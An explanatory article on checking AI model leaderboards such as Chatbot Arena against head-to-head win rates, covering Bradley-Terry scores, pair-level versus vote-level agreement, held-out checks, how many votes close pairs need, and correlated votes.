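# Head-to-head win rates as a check on AI model rankings

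## What the check is and how it is used

People often rank AI language models by pairwise comparison. A person or another AI model reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one, and a statistical procedure turns thousands or millions of these picks into a leaderboard. The *head-to-head win rate* is the share of comparisons between two particular models that one of them wins. It offers a way to check the leaderboard, because a model ranked above another should win most of the comparisons between them. The check takes little extra work, since the votes already exist. A pass might mean that the ranking is right, or only that it agrees with the data behind it. How much a pass shows also depends a good deal on how someone measures the agreement and which votes they count.

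### How the comparisons come about

The main leaderboard of human votes is Chatbot Arena, a free website that a group of mostly Berkeley researchers opened in April 2023 and that now runs under the name Arena. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure in *Chatbot Arena*. A visitor types any prompt they like, and the site shows answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can keep chatting with both until ready to vote, then picks one or presses "tie" or "both are bad". The names appear only after the vote. Votes cast once the visitor knows the names don't count towards the official rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*, and the site draws a new pair of models after each vote. Chiang and colleagues also filter out conversations that contain the name of a model or company, because it could reveal which model is answering.

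By January 2024, the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users on about 50 models. On November 22, 2026, Arena (2026) listed 9,241,799 votes and 427 models on its text leaderboard. The top two models were seven points apart.

Other groups have copied the format. The French government runs an arena called Compar:IA, and *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) uses 137,293 votes on 116 models from it. Only 72% of those votes compared randomly paired models. In another 19%, users chose the two models themselves.

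These are all *decisive votes*, votes that name a winner. Analysts differ on how to treat the rest. *What Wins a Vote?* drops ties, while *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), which works with votes from Arena, drops only the "both bad" votes and counts a tie as half a win for each side. The choice changes the result of the check, as an example below shows.

The other kind of leaderboard replaces the voter with an *automated judge*, a language model prompted to pick the better answer. This lets researchers run more comparisons than volunteers would complete. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026), each of five judges compared every possible pair of 22 models on 750 prompts, for a total of 173,250 comparisons per judge. Automated judges also have biases, such as favoring whichever answer comes first. The arena in *Before the Action* (2026), which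 tests how well models come up with hypotheses, therefore gives the judge each matchup twice, with the order swapped, and averages the two verdicts.

Many judge-based benchmarks save money by comparing every model only with one fixed reference model, the *anchor*. With 22 models and 750 prompts, this takes 16,500 comparisons per judge. But most pairs of models are then never compared directly, so the head-to-head check can't be used on them.

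### From votes to scores

The simplest ranking orders models by raw win rate, the number of comparisons each model won divided by the number it took part in. Suppose four models, A to D, meet one another in every combination, with 100 decisive votes per pair:

| Pair | Votes | Fitted chance that the first-named model wins |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | 55–45 | 55.2% |
| A–C | 62–38 | 64.7% |
| A–D | 70–30 | 67.1% |
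| B–C | 58–42 | 59.9% |
| B–D | 64–36 | 62.3% |
| C–D | 48–52 | 52.6% |

(The last column comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which the next few paragraphs explain.) A wins 187 of its 300 comparisons, B 167, C 128 and D 118, so the ranking is A, B, C, D.

Raw win rates work here because every model faced the same opponents. If D had played only C, its raw win rate would be 52%, putting it in second place just ahead of B at 51.5%, even though C loses to both A and B. Large arenas regularly have this problem because models join at different times and the site doesn't draw all pairs equally often.

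The usual remedy is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a single number, its score $s$, and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two scores:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

The gap $s_i - s_j$ equals the *log-odds* that $i$ beats $j$, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its chance of winning to its chance of losing. Equal scores mean an even contest. A computer fits the model by finding the scores that make the observed votes most probable (maximum likelihood). Only differences matter, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Leaderboards generally rescale the scores to resemble chess ratings, where a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one. In the example, the fitted scores are about 0.38, 0.17, −0.23 and −0.33, which puts A about 124 points above D on the chess-style scale. If D had met only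 C, the fit would place it just above C and well below B, which seems right given the votes.

The Bradley-Terry model is much older than language models. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces it to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in the 1920s and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who rediscovered it in 1952. Chatbot Arena began with Elo ratings, the chess system that adjusts both players' ratings after each game, and switched to the Bradley-Terry model in December 2023. LMSYS, the group that ran the site, wrote in a post that month, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), that it switched to get more stable ratings and more precise confidence intervals. The code for the current leaderboards is public, as LMArena's *Arena-Rank* explains, so anyone can refit the scores using the votes that the site has released.

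### Two ways of counting agreement

Someone running the check can count either model pairs or individual votes. *Pair-level agreement* is the share of model pairs in which the higher-ranked model wins most of the votes. *Vote-level agreement* is the share of all votes that go to the higher-ranked model in the pair.

In the example, the higher-ranked model wins the majority of votes in every pair except C–D, so pair-level agreement is 5 out of 6, or 83%. Vote-level agreement is the share of all votes that went to the higher-ranked model in each pair, which is (55 + 62 + 70 + 58 + 64 + 48) / 600 = 357/600, or 59.5%. Both figures come from the same votes and the same ranking, so readers need to know which measure is being reported to interpret either one. Without that, a reader told "83% agreement" will probably think the ranking is solid, while one told "59.5%" may wonder whether it beats a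 coin toss by enough to matter.

Pair-level and vote-level agreement differ because pair-level agreement ignores margins, so a 51–49 result counts as much as a 95–5 result. Vote-level agreement reflects margins, but it gives more weight to pairs with more votes and depends on how ties are counted. If each pair in the example had also produced 20 ties, and an analyst counted each tie as half a win for both sides, vote-level agreement would drop from 59.5% to 57.9%, while pair-level agreement would stay at 5 out of 6.

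The one failure in the example also deserves less weight than it seems to get. Two evenly matched models would split 100 votes at least as unevenly as 48–52 about three times in four. Pair-level agreement counts such a near-tie the same as a real upset, so anyone reporting it should also report the size of the misses.

Checking the scores against head-to-head win rates is only partly circular, even though both come from the same votes. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains this by counting free parameters. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairwise win probabilities for $n$ models, and the Bradley-Terry model has to describe them all with $n-1$ numbers. For four models that is six probabilities from three numbers, and for Arena's 427 it is 90,951 from 426. The scores cannot match every pair, and no set of scores could describe models in a rock-paper-scissors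 relation, where each beats one rival and loses to another.

The scores do match each model's total number of wins. Hamilton and colleagues call this the retrodictive criterion. Given who played whom, the fitted model predicts as many wins for each competitor as it actually had. In the fitted column above, for example, A's three chances add up to 1.87, and A won 187 votes. As long as the number of meetings per pair stays fixed, the scores depend only on these totals.

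Head-to-head records contain information that the scores discard. If four votes moved in each of three pairs in the example, so that B–C became 62–38, B–D became 60–40 and C–D became 52–48, every model would have as many wins as before. The scores and ranking would stay the same, but pair-level agreement would rise to 6 out of 6. The check tests whether the individual results are compatible with a single order from best to worst.

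### The check in practice

Published uses of the check range from a picture for readers to inspect to a formal test, and the picture is the more common.

The check dates back to the beginning of Chatbot Arena. The May 2023 launch post, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), which has the same main title as the December post, contains two grids. One shows the share of non-tied battles that each model won against each other model, and the other shows the shares that the Elo ratings predicted. LMSYS compared the grids by eye and concluded that the ratings predicted win rates "relatively well". According to an early Arena leaderboard update, RWKV-4-Raven-14B, then in sixth place, won more than half of its non-tied matches against every other open-source model except Vicuna.

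The Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS) in Germany publishes the data needed to calculate both measures. The rankings page of its moderation arena has one grid showing each row model's win rate against each column model, excluding ties, and another showing the number of decisive battles behind each win rate. With the models in ranking order, pair-level agreement is the share of cells above the diagonal that exceed one half. Vote-level agreement is the average of those same cells, weighted by their battle counts. The counts also distinguish a 67% win rate based on two wins in three battles from one based on 200 in 300.

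*Creativity Benchmark* (2025) also pairs Bradley-Terry scores with a grid of raw head-to-head win rates, in a study where people chose between marketing ideas from different models. Based on the scores, the top model would win only about 61% of comparisons with the bottom one, so even models at opposite ends of a leaderboard can be close.

MedArena turns the check into a significance test. It is an arena where clinicians sign in with professional credentials and vote on answers to their own medical questions. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,571 preferences across 12 models by November 1, 2025, and ranks the ten models that had enough votes. It gives each model a p-value against the next model down, computed by resampling the votes 1,000 times. A small p-value means that chance alone would rarely give the higher model such a large lead.

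The ten ranked models give nine comparisons between neighbors, and only one has a p-value below the customary 0.05. GPT-4o, in second place, beats a search-equipped Llama model from Perplexity, in third, with a p-value of 0.047. This is weak evidence, because nine independent tests at the 0.05 level would produce at least one such result by chance more than a third of the time. The comparison between first and second place has a p-value of 0.149. Three comparisons lower in the ranking have p-values of 0.657, 0.93 and 1, which suggests that the lower-ranked model did about as well or better, although the description of the calculation is too brief to be sure.

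The test compares only neighbouring models, where the differences are smallest, and it has very few votes to work with, so this result should not be read as eight failures in nine. The 1,571 preferences, ties included, average about 24 for each of the 66 possible pairs of 12 models. Wu and colleagues list the small number of votes per matchup as a limitation. A ranking can quite reliably show which models belong near the top and which near the bottom while giving almost no information about whether the fourth model is better than the fifth. The next-model test is strict because it checks the part of the ranking that the data can least support, and it is useful for a reader choosing between two adjacent models.

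### Three things a pass might show

People use a good head-to-head record to support claims of very different strength: that the ranking fits the votes behind it, that it predicts future votes, or that it places the better models higher.

Fit is the weakest of these. An *in-sample* check tests it using the same votes that built the ranking, which biases the result in the ranking's favour. If two identical models receive 100 votes that amount to coin tosses, one will rank first unless the votes split exactly 50–50. Pair-level agreement is then necessarily 100%, and vote-level agreement averages about 54%, even though the models do not differ.

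With more models, the effect gets weaker but doesn't go away. In the four-model example, the fitted chance that C beats D was 52.6%. Without the C–D votes, the fit relies on how C and D each did against A and B, and the chance rises to 57.5%. The check therefore compared the 48–52 result with scores that this result had already pulled towards itself.

In the *Age of LLM* (2026) benchmark, models play a strategy game against one another, and the leaderboard ranks them by points per match. Because some models drew harder opponents, the researchers also fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the same matches. The paper sensibly presents these scores as a safeguard against gross distortion and explicitly not as evidence that the ranking is stable. Showing stability, according to the paper, would take at least 20 matches per pairing, with sides swapped, and repeated runs.

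To support the claim about prediction, the check has to be *held-out*, which means fitting the scores on some of the votes and measuring agreement on the rest. For the two identical models, vote-level agreement on new votes falls back to 50%, as it should. The held-out votes can be a random sample, all votes after a certain date, or every vote on a particular pair. Holding out a whole pair is a harder test of the Bradley-Terry assumption, because the scores have to predict the result for a pair whose votes were not used to fit them. Leaving out C–D was a small example of this, and the prediction missed by 9.5 points (57.5% against 48%), which is not surprising with only 100 votes per pair.

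Passing a held-out check is evidence only that a ranking predicts more votes of the same kind. Wu and colleagues point out that Arena's voters are mostly laypeople who spend a few seconds on a choice, whereas clinicians on MedArena take two and a half minutes on average. A ranking might therefore predict future Arena votes very well and still be a poor guide to what doctors prefer.

Most readers of a leaderboard care about the claim about quality, but agreement among the votes cannot establish it. Suppose every voter picked the longer answer, and each model always wrote more than the next. The leaderboard would rank the models by length. Pair-level and vote-level agreement would both be 100%, on old votes and on new ones, but the ranking would not show whether any of the answers were correct. Real voters are not that bad, but Wu and colleagues raise the same worry about their own clinicians,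 who might favour answers that are wrong but persuasive. Checking quality requires an *outside criterion*, a measure of quality that doesn't come from the votes, such as accuracy on questions with known answers.

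## What win rate a correct ranking predicts

Vote-level agreement depends mostly on how far apart the models are, so a perfect ranking can produce 52% and a ranking with a mistake in it can produce 76%. Whether a figure is good or bad can only be judged against what a correct ranking of the same models would have given.

### From score gaps to win rates

The Bradley-Terry model gives the expected figure for any pair. On the Elo-style scale, with $d$ as the score gap between two models, the higher-scored one should win this share of the decisive votes:

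$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

This is the formula from the previous section with the scores rescaled. *ArtifactArena* (2026), in which objects built by AI models compete in games, uses this version. The formula gives these win rates:

| Score gap | Expected win rate of the higher-scored model |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 51.4% |
| 20 points | 52.9% |
| 50 points | 57.1% |
| 100 points | 64.0% |
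| 200 points | 76.0% |
| 400 points | 90.9% |

Up to a gap of about 100 points, every 10 points add roughly 1.4 percentage points to the higher-ranked model's expected win rate. The top ten models on Arena's text leaderboard of November 22, 2026 scored between 1,501 and 1,527, so the first should beat the tenth in only 53.7% of votes. The average gap across their 45 pairings is just under 10 points. If every score were exactly right and every pair met equally often, about 51.4% of votes would agree with the ranking.

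Now take four models spaced 200 points apart. A correct ranking of these gives 84.4%. If someone ranks the middle two the wrong way round, agreement drops to 75.8%, which is still 24 points higher than the flawless ranking of Arena's top ten would get. (The same problem comes up when researchers grade automated judges on a mix of close and distant pairs, as a later section describes.)

In the previous section's four-model example, the higher-ranked models won almost exactly as often as the scores predicted. Agreement was 59.5%, and the fitted chances for the six pairs average 60.3%, so the scores themselves predicted a result not far above a coin toss.

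Real votes vary in the same way. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, replayed three public sets of arena votes in the order people cast them. Each rating system predicted a vote using only earlier votes, then updated its ratings. With ties left out, a version of Bradley-Terry picked the winner in 60.9% of votes on text models, 64.6% on search-equipped models and 69.5% on models that handle images. Two other rating systems, Glicko-2 and TrueSkill, came within a percentage point of these rates on each set. If all pairs in a set had the same rating gap, the three rates would correspond to gaps of about 77, 105 and 143 points.

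This doesn't make the image leaderboard the most accurate of the three. It may compare more unequal models, or its voters may agree with one another more, and either would widen the gaps between scores. Too few votes could explain part of the difference, since the text set has only about 70 per pair (106,000 votes across 55 models). But the search set has the most votes per pair, around 300, and falls in the middle.

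Anyone using the table has to know what a point means on their leaderboard. Arena says it multiplies its fitted coefficients by 400 and adds 1,000, a step it calls "purely cosmetic". This doesn't change the order of the models, but the predicted win rates depend on whether the coefficients are natural or base-ten logarithms of the odds. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* treats them as natural logarithms and gets 56% for a 100-point gap and 73% for a 400-point gap. *RSI Arena* (2026), which fits its ratings the way Arena's leaderboard does, also multiplies by 400 but gets 64% for 100 points, so it must be using base ten. An analyst who applied the natural-log conversion to a base-ten leaderboard would expect 56% from pairs that really split 64–36, and would wrongly conclude that the higher-ranked models were winning more often than their ratings predicted. The analyst can use the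 votes to check the conversion, because only the right one makes the predicted wins add up to the actual wins.

*RSI Arena* also limits its 64% to answers that do not differ in style. Its main rating adjusts for features such as length and formatting, as the default view of Arena's leaderboard has done since May 2025. The adjusted score estimates how a model would do if both answers had the same style. Raw win rates still include the effect of style, so they can differ from the table even if the ranking is correct. To compare the two fairly, an analyst has to add the style effect back into the prediction.

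### Comparing observed with predicted rates

Comparing win rates at different score gaps is a better test than a single agreement figure, because the expected rate depends on the gap. The analyst groups the votes by the gap between the two models' scores (say 0 to 20 points, 20 to 50, and so on), then compares the share that the higher-ranked models won in each group with the average share predicted from the scores. Some difference will come from chance. For rates near one half, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points with 1,000 votes and 1 percentage point with 10,000.

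If the observed win rates on new votes are closer to half than predicted at every score gap, the scores are too spread out. This tends to happen when the scores are fitted to few votes, so that luck accounts for some of the differences between them. If the rates match the predictions at small gaps but fall short at large ones, the curve probably has the wrong shape. Both patterns can occur when the order is correct. The order is in doubt if the higher-ranked model wins less than half the time, by more than chance would explain.

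*Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) describes a way to learn the curve from the data instead of assuming its shape. The only requirement is that a wider gap never means a lower win rate. The method alternates between fitting the scores and fitting the curve, holding the other fixed each time. When fitting the curve, it averages neighboring win rates that fall as the gap grows. For example, observed rates of 52%, 58%, 55% and 70% at four increasing gaps would become 52%, 56.5%, 56.5% and 70%. The learned curve can also stay flat at 50% across small gaps, so that two models with slightly different scores are treated as tied when there is too little data to separate them.

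In Yamasaki's experiments on football, baseball and tennis results, this could improve both the predicted win rates and the rankings. Hamilton and colleagues note that the usual alternative to the logistic curve, one based on the normal distribution, generally gives a very similar fit, so I expect a smaller benefit for a typical arena.

Grouping by gap can hide problems with individual pairs. If one model beats its rival more often than predicted, and another pair with the same gap errs the other way, the group as a whole looks fine. The analyst should therefore check the pairs one by one as well. These are the misses in the four-model example, with 100 votes per pair:

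| Pair | Predicted wins for the first-named model | Actual wins | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 55.2 | 55 | −0.2 |
| A–C | 64.7 | 62 | −2.7 |
| A–D | 67.1 | 70 | +2.9 |
| B–C | 59.9 | 58 | −1.9 |
| B–D | 62.3 | 64 | +1.7 |
| C–D | 52.6 | 48 | −4.6 |

The standard chi-squared test squares each miss, divides the square by the variance expected from chance, and adds up the results. With six pairs and three free scores, chance would produce a total larger than the 1.8 found here about 61% of the time. The six results together, including C–D, are therefore consistent with the fitted scores.

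### What the fit guarantees in advance

A's misses in that table add up to zero (−0.2 − 2.7 + 2.9), and so do every other model's, once the signs are reversed for pairs in which it comes second. The fitting procedure forces this. When the score $s_i$ of model $i$ changes, the log-likelihood $\ell$ of the votes changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_i} = w_i - \sum_j m_{ij}\, p_{ij}$$

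where $w_i$ is the number of votes that model $i$ won, $m_{ij}$ is the number of votes between $i$ and $j$, and $p_{ij}$ is the fitted chance that $i$ wins. If a model has won more votes than its score predicts, raising the score makes the observed votes more probable. The best fit is the point where the two totals are equal for every model, which is the retrodictive criterion from the previous section.

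A less obvious result follows. Multiply each model's equation by its score and add the equations together, and the result is

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} (s_i - s_j)(c_{ij} - m_{ij}\, p_{ij}) = 0$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the number of votes that $i$ won against $j$. In other words, if each miss counts in proportion to the score gap, the misses cancel exactly, whatever the votes were. Since the higher-scored model's predicted chance is always above one half, agreement weighted by the gap must also come out above one half, unless all the scores are equal.

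An in-sample comparison can't show that the scores are too spread out overall, because fitting the scores has already adjusted their spread to match the same votes. It can still show that the curve has the wrong shape or that particular pairs don't fit.

When every pair of models meets equally often, the Bradley-Terry ranking is the order of total wins. If two models have different scores, the higher-scored one has a better fitted chance against every third model and a better than even chance against the other, so its expected wins are higher. Each model's expected wins equal its actual wins, so the higher-scored model also has more actual wins. The check then tests whether the models with the most total wins also tend to win their individual matchups, but the totals are just the sums of those matchup results.

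Even so, a ranking can fail an in-sample check when models beat each other in a circle. Suppose A beats C by 64 votes to 36, but B beats A by 58 to 42 and C beats B by 58 to 42. The totals are 106 for A, 100 for B and 94 for C, so the ranking is A, B, C. But the higher-ranked model wins only one of the three pairs and gets 148 of the 300 votes, or 49.3%.

With only two models, the check can't catch any ranking errors, as the previous section's example of two identical models showed. In that example, the leader's advantage comes from luck and is larger on average when there are fewer votes. After 10 votes, the leader's share is 50% with probability 0.246, 60% with probability 0.410, 70% with probability 0.234, and 80% or more with probability 0.109, for an average of 62.3%. The average falls to 54.0% after 100 votes and 51.3% after 1,000. It exceeds 50% by about 40 percentage points divided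 by the square root of the number of votes.

By the conversion formula, a 62.3% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 87 points and a 54.0% win rate to about 28 points, so 100 votes between identical models can easily produce an apparent gap as wide as Arena's whole top ten.

### Votes kept out of the fit

Held-out votes remove this gain, because the luck that put a model ahead does not carry over to new votes. But held-out agreement also reflects any mistakes in the ranking, so when the real difference is small, it can be lower than a correct ranking would achieve. If two models are 20 points apart, the better one wins 52.9% of votes in the long run. When they are ranked on 100 votes, with a coin toss to break a tie, the leader's share of those votes averages 54.6%, which is too high. The leader's share of new votes averages 51.2%, which is too low, because the better model comes out ahead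 only about 72% of the time.

Researchers can also use held-out results to compare two ways of fitting the scores. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (Yan, 2025) extends the model to include outside factors, such as home advantage in sports. It also proposes a rank-based measure of fit, the share of games in which one model gave the actual result a higher probability than the other did. The version with home advantage gave the actual result a higher probability than plain Bradley-Terry did in 59% of the 1,230 games of the 2018–19 NBA regular season. Using the same fitted scores, it did so in 56% of the 82 games after the regular season.

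The measure adds little to the check discussed here. It only compares two fits, and the better one may still be poor. In this example, it is also close to a count of home wins, because adding a home advantage raises the home team's predicted chance in nearly every game. The result, 56% of 82 games, is only about one standard error above half. The measure could still help test whether a correction to an arena's scores, such as an adjustment for answer length, improves predictions of new votes.

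Yan's simulations are more relevant because they show a limit of held-out checks. In one, the lower-numbered of any two competitors always has an advantage, like a team that plays every game at home. Plain Bradley-Terry counts this advantage as part of the competitors' strength. The largest error in its scores grew rapidly as the advantage increased, and adding competitors, which also added results, did not reduce it.

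New results from the same simulation would contain the same advantage, so they would tend to agree with the mistaken scores. The same would be true of new votes in the earlier example of voters who always pick the longer answer.

### How many votes a close pair needs

A check on a single pair also needs enough votes to tell the expected rate from one half. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a convenient rule. If $\delta$ is the margin, meaning the win rate minus one half, the number of decisive votes needed is about

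$$n \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

With this many votes, a two-sided test at the 5% level has a 90% chance of detecting the difference. The rule assumes that the votes are independent, which the next section examines. Lee found almost no repeated prompts within Arena's well-sampled pairs.

For a 20-point gap, the margin is 0.0288 and the rule gives about 3,200 votes. Halving the gap quadruples the number of votes needed, so a 10-point gap requires about 12,700. A 50-point gap requires about 515 and a 100-point gap about 134. The seven-point gap between Arena's top two models would require about 26,000 decisive votes between those two. Spread evenly over all 90,951 possible pairs, Arena's 9.2 million votes would come to about 100 per pair, including ties. In practice, the votes are concentrated on models that were available at the same time, so some pairs have far more and many have none.

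The leaderboard may still establish a gap between two models when their direct votes are too few to confirm it, because votes from their matchups with other models also help determine their scores. That extra precision depends on the Bradley-Terry assumption, though, which is part of what the check is supposed to test.

Pair-level agreement depends only on which model is ahead, so checking it takes fewer votes than a significance test. When two models are 20 points apart, the better one leads 95% of the time after about 820 votes. When they are 10 points apart, it leads about 74% of the time after 500 votes, so a correct ranking would disagree with the head-to-head results on roughly a quarter of such pairs.

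Lee suggests running a small pilot to estimate the margin before applying the rule. In Lee's example, one of two Arena models wins 56% of 50 pilot votes, a margin of 0.06, which means the test needs about 731 votes. Arena pairs typically have at most 500, so Lee concludes that finding no difference would reflect the limited number of votes and would not show that the models are equal.

I agree with the conclusion, but 50 votes are too few to estimate the margin usefully. If two models were identical, one would still lead by an average of 5.6 percentage points after 50 votes, almost exactly the lead in the example. The number of votes actually needed could be 200 or many thousands, or there could be no difference to detect.

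Lee also counted how many real pairs are near-ties, defined as a margin of at most 0.10, which corresponds to a gap of about 70 points or less:

| Data | Near-ties | Median margin among them | Votes needed at that margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, pairs with at least 200 decisive votes | 6 of 34 | 0.072 | 506 |
| MT-Bench, a benchmark with a fixed set of prompts | 3 of 15 | 0.037 | 1,878 |
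| BigCodeArena, where voters can run the code | 27 of 66 | 0.049 | 1,364 |

These figures probably understate the problem for today's leading models. The median margin among Lee's 34 Arena pairs was 0.321, or about 265 points, and a pair with that margin needs only 26 votes. Lee attributes the wide margins to selection, since pairs with a clear winner tended to attract more votes. By contrast, if the current scores are right, all 45 pairs among Arena's top ten are near-ties. The BigCodeArena count is less reliable because it includes pairs with as few as 10 decisive votes. With 10 votes, about a third of truly equal pairs would miss the near-tie cutoff by chance, and some unequal pairs would fall inside it.

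If a third of all votes are ties, it takes about 4,800 votes to get 3,200 decisive ones. Counting each tie as half a win doesn't help, because with the same share of ties, a 100-point gap would produce a win rate of 59.3% instead of 64.0%.

Findings are mixed on whether a high tie rate is separate evidence that two models are close. Lee found a median tie rate of 21.1% among Arena's near-tie pairs, compared with 11.4% among all well-sampled pairs. Tang and colleagues found almost no relation between rating gaps and ties, except that the widest tenth of gaps had slightly fewer. Ties were more common on very easy prompts and on highly objective ones. The two results may be compatible, because Lee's pairs were mostly very unequal, and both studies found fewer ties when the gap was large. Among models of similar strength, ties probably depend more on the prompt than on the models.

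*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that doesn't require fixing the number of votes in advance. For each model, the method keeps a running total of the evidence that this model is better. Both totals start at 1. A vote for a model might multiply its total by 1.2 and the other model's by 0.8, though the exact factors depend on the margin so far. Testing stops when either total reaches 20, and the chance of naming the worse model is then at most 5%. An ordinary significance test loses this guarantee if someone checks it repeatedly and stops at the first significant result.

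The method also picks prompts on which people are expected to have a clear preference, and weights the votes to correct for this choice. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues report that it can rank models using about 7% to 22% of the full evaluation budget. Much of the reduction comes from stopping early on easy pairs and from a sorting procedure that skips many pairs. Close pairs still need many votes. With ideal factors but without the gain from prompt selection, a pair 100 points apart would take about 75 votes on average, and a pair 20 points apart about 1,800.

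The benefit of prompt selection is less certain. Lee tested a simpler scheme on existing Arena votes, focusing on the types of prompt that seemed to separate the models best, and found no improvement on average. Prompt selection also makes the raw votes unsuitable for a simple head-to-head check, because the prompts are chosen to produce clear preferences. An analyst would have to apply the same weights before comparing the win rates with the table.

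For existing votes, Lee recommends reporting the win rate with the smallest margin the data could have detected. With 500 decisive votes, that margin is about 0.073, or a gap of roughly 50 points. If the higher-ranked model doesn't win significantly more than half of those votes, a lead of 100 points is very hard to believe. A lead of 10 or 20 points is still possible, since there may have been too few votes to detect it.

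## When comparisons are not independent

The vote counts and margins of error in the previous section assume that each vote is independent. But comparisons often share a model, an answer or a judge, and a site may use earlier votes to decide which models meet next. Most kinds of sharing leave less information in the data than the same number of independent comparisons would provide, so an agreement figure is less certain than it looks. A few also change the figure itself.

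### Pairs that share a model

Suppose two rankings of the same ten models, such as a leaderboard and a ranking by exam accuracy, put 29 of the 45 pairs in the same order. They agree on 64.4% of the pairs, whereas two unrelated rankings would agree on half on average. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs ordered alike minus the share ordered differently, is (29 − 16)/45, or 0.29.

An analyst who treats the 45 pairs as 45 coin tosses gets a standard error of 0.075. The result is then 1.9 standard errors above one half (z ≈ 1.9), on the edge of what people usually call significant. But the pairs overlap. If both rankings put A above B and B above C, they have no choice but to agree on A and C as well. Kendall's formula for two unrelated orderings of $n$ models allows for this. It gives the share of pairs ordered alike a standard error of

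$$\sqrt{\frac{2n+5}{18\,n(n-1)}}$$

For ten models the standard error is 0.124, so agreement on 29 of the 45 pairs is only 1.2 standard errors above one half. Two unrelated orderings agree on 29 or more pairs about 15% of the time, compared with about 4% for 29 or more heads in 45 coin tosses.

For $n$ models, the variance in Kendall's formula is $(2n+5)/9$ times what it would be if the pairs were independent coin tosses. This factor grows with $n$, so the number of pairs on a leaderboard grows much faster than the evidence they provide. For ten models the factor is 2.8, so the 45 pairs provide about as much evidence as 16 independent ones. For 100 models, the 4,950 pairs provide about as much as 217 independent ones.

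The formula applies when both results are complete orderings. Head-to-head records may not form one, because each pair has separate votes and A can lose to C even if A beats B and B beats C. If all ten models were equally good, the 45 majorities would be 45 independent coin tosses, and 0.075 would be the right standard error for any ranking fixed in advance.

To test whether a ranking matches the head-to-head results better than an arbitrary one would, an analyst can shuffle the model names in the ranking thousands of times and count the agreements with those results each time. This is more useful than testing the ranking against the idea that all the models are equal, which few people believe. If the head-to-head results fit a single order, the shuffled counts vary as much as Kendall's formula predicts. They vary less when more of the results form cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and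 C beats A.

### Answers that serve in many comparisons

Automated judges often compare the same answer many times. A full round robin of 12 models on 492 prompts has 66 pairs per prompt and 32,472 judgments in all, but only 5,904 answers. Each answer takes part in 11 judgments. If a model happens to write a bad answer to one prompt, it will probably lose all 11.

Reusing answers across comparisons affects the margin of error for a model's overall win rate, which comes from 5,412 judgments but only 492 of the model's own answers. For example, if the models were equally good on average and the judge always put the 12 answers to a prompt in a consistent order, the standard error of a model's win rate would be 1.4 percentage points, twice the 0.7 that independent judgments would give. The margin of error for a single pair isn't affected, because the 492 judgments between two models use each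 answer once.

Dependence also makes estimates of vote-level agreement less precise. In the same simple case, the 66 judgments on each prompt amount to one ordering of 12 answers, so Kendall's formula applies to each prompt separately. The 32,472 judgments give about as much precision as 10,000 independent ones. Real judges are less consistent than this, so less precision is lost.

The usual remedy is to resample whole groups. The analyst draws 492 prompts at random from the original set, with replacement, so some prompts appear more than once and others drop out. All 66 judgments for a prompt are included each time it is drawn. The analyst recomputes the agreement, repeats the procedure perhaps 1,000 times, and uses the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Drawing individual judgments would break up the groups and make the interval too narrow.

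The right group to resample depends on the claim. Resampling prompts shows how much the result might change with other prompts. Resampling voters, each with all of their votes, shows how much it might change with other voters, and resampling whole model families does the same for other models. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tried several of these methods on Arena votes in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, a study of comparisons between related models. Resampling families gave wider intervals than resampling pairs or voters. Their main dataset has 1.14 million decisive votes but only 17 pairs of versions of the same model, from 12 families. For a claim about model versions in general, the number of families limits the precision much more than the number of votes does.

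Repeated prompts seem to be a minor problem on Arena, where users write their own. Among model pairs with at least 200 decisive votes, Lee found that over 99.9% of prompts occurred only once within the pair. When Lee kept one vote per prompt, no pair's win rate changed by as much as 0.1 percentage points. Standard errors that allow for correlation within prompts were also nearly identical to ordinary ones, but this adds little evidence, because the two must be close when nearly every prompt has only one vote.

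Lee identified prompts by Arena's question ID, so two users who typed the same words may have counted as two prompts. This probably doesn't matter much, since Bakshi and colleagues removed duplicate prompts from their data and their estimates hardly changed. Lee's count also doesn't measure how often the same people vote, or how often prompts recur across different model pairs.

### Why Arena results vary more than expected

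Even a tiny correlation matters if all the votes on a pair share it. If $\rho$ is the correlation between any two votes, then $n$ votes are worth

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. This number can never exceed $1/\rho$, however many votes come in. Lee's sample-size rule asks for about 1,051 votes to detect a 55% win rate. With a correlation of 0.0001, the requirement rises to 1,174. With a correlation of 0.001, no number of votes is enough, because they can never be worth more than 1,000 independent ones.

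Bakshi and colleagues used the chi-squared statistic from the previous section to gauge how large the problem is on Arena. The statistic compares the squared misses with the variance expected from chance, and should average about 1 per degree of freedom (roughly, per pair) if the votes are independent and the model fits. It was 1.71 in a log of votes from April 2023 to August 2024 and 1.13 in a release from 2025. Standard errors that ignore this extra variation are too small by a factor of about 1.31 in the older data and 1.06 in the newer.

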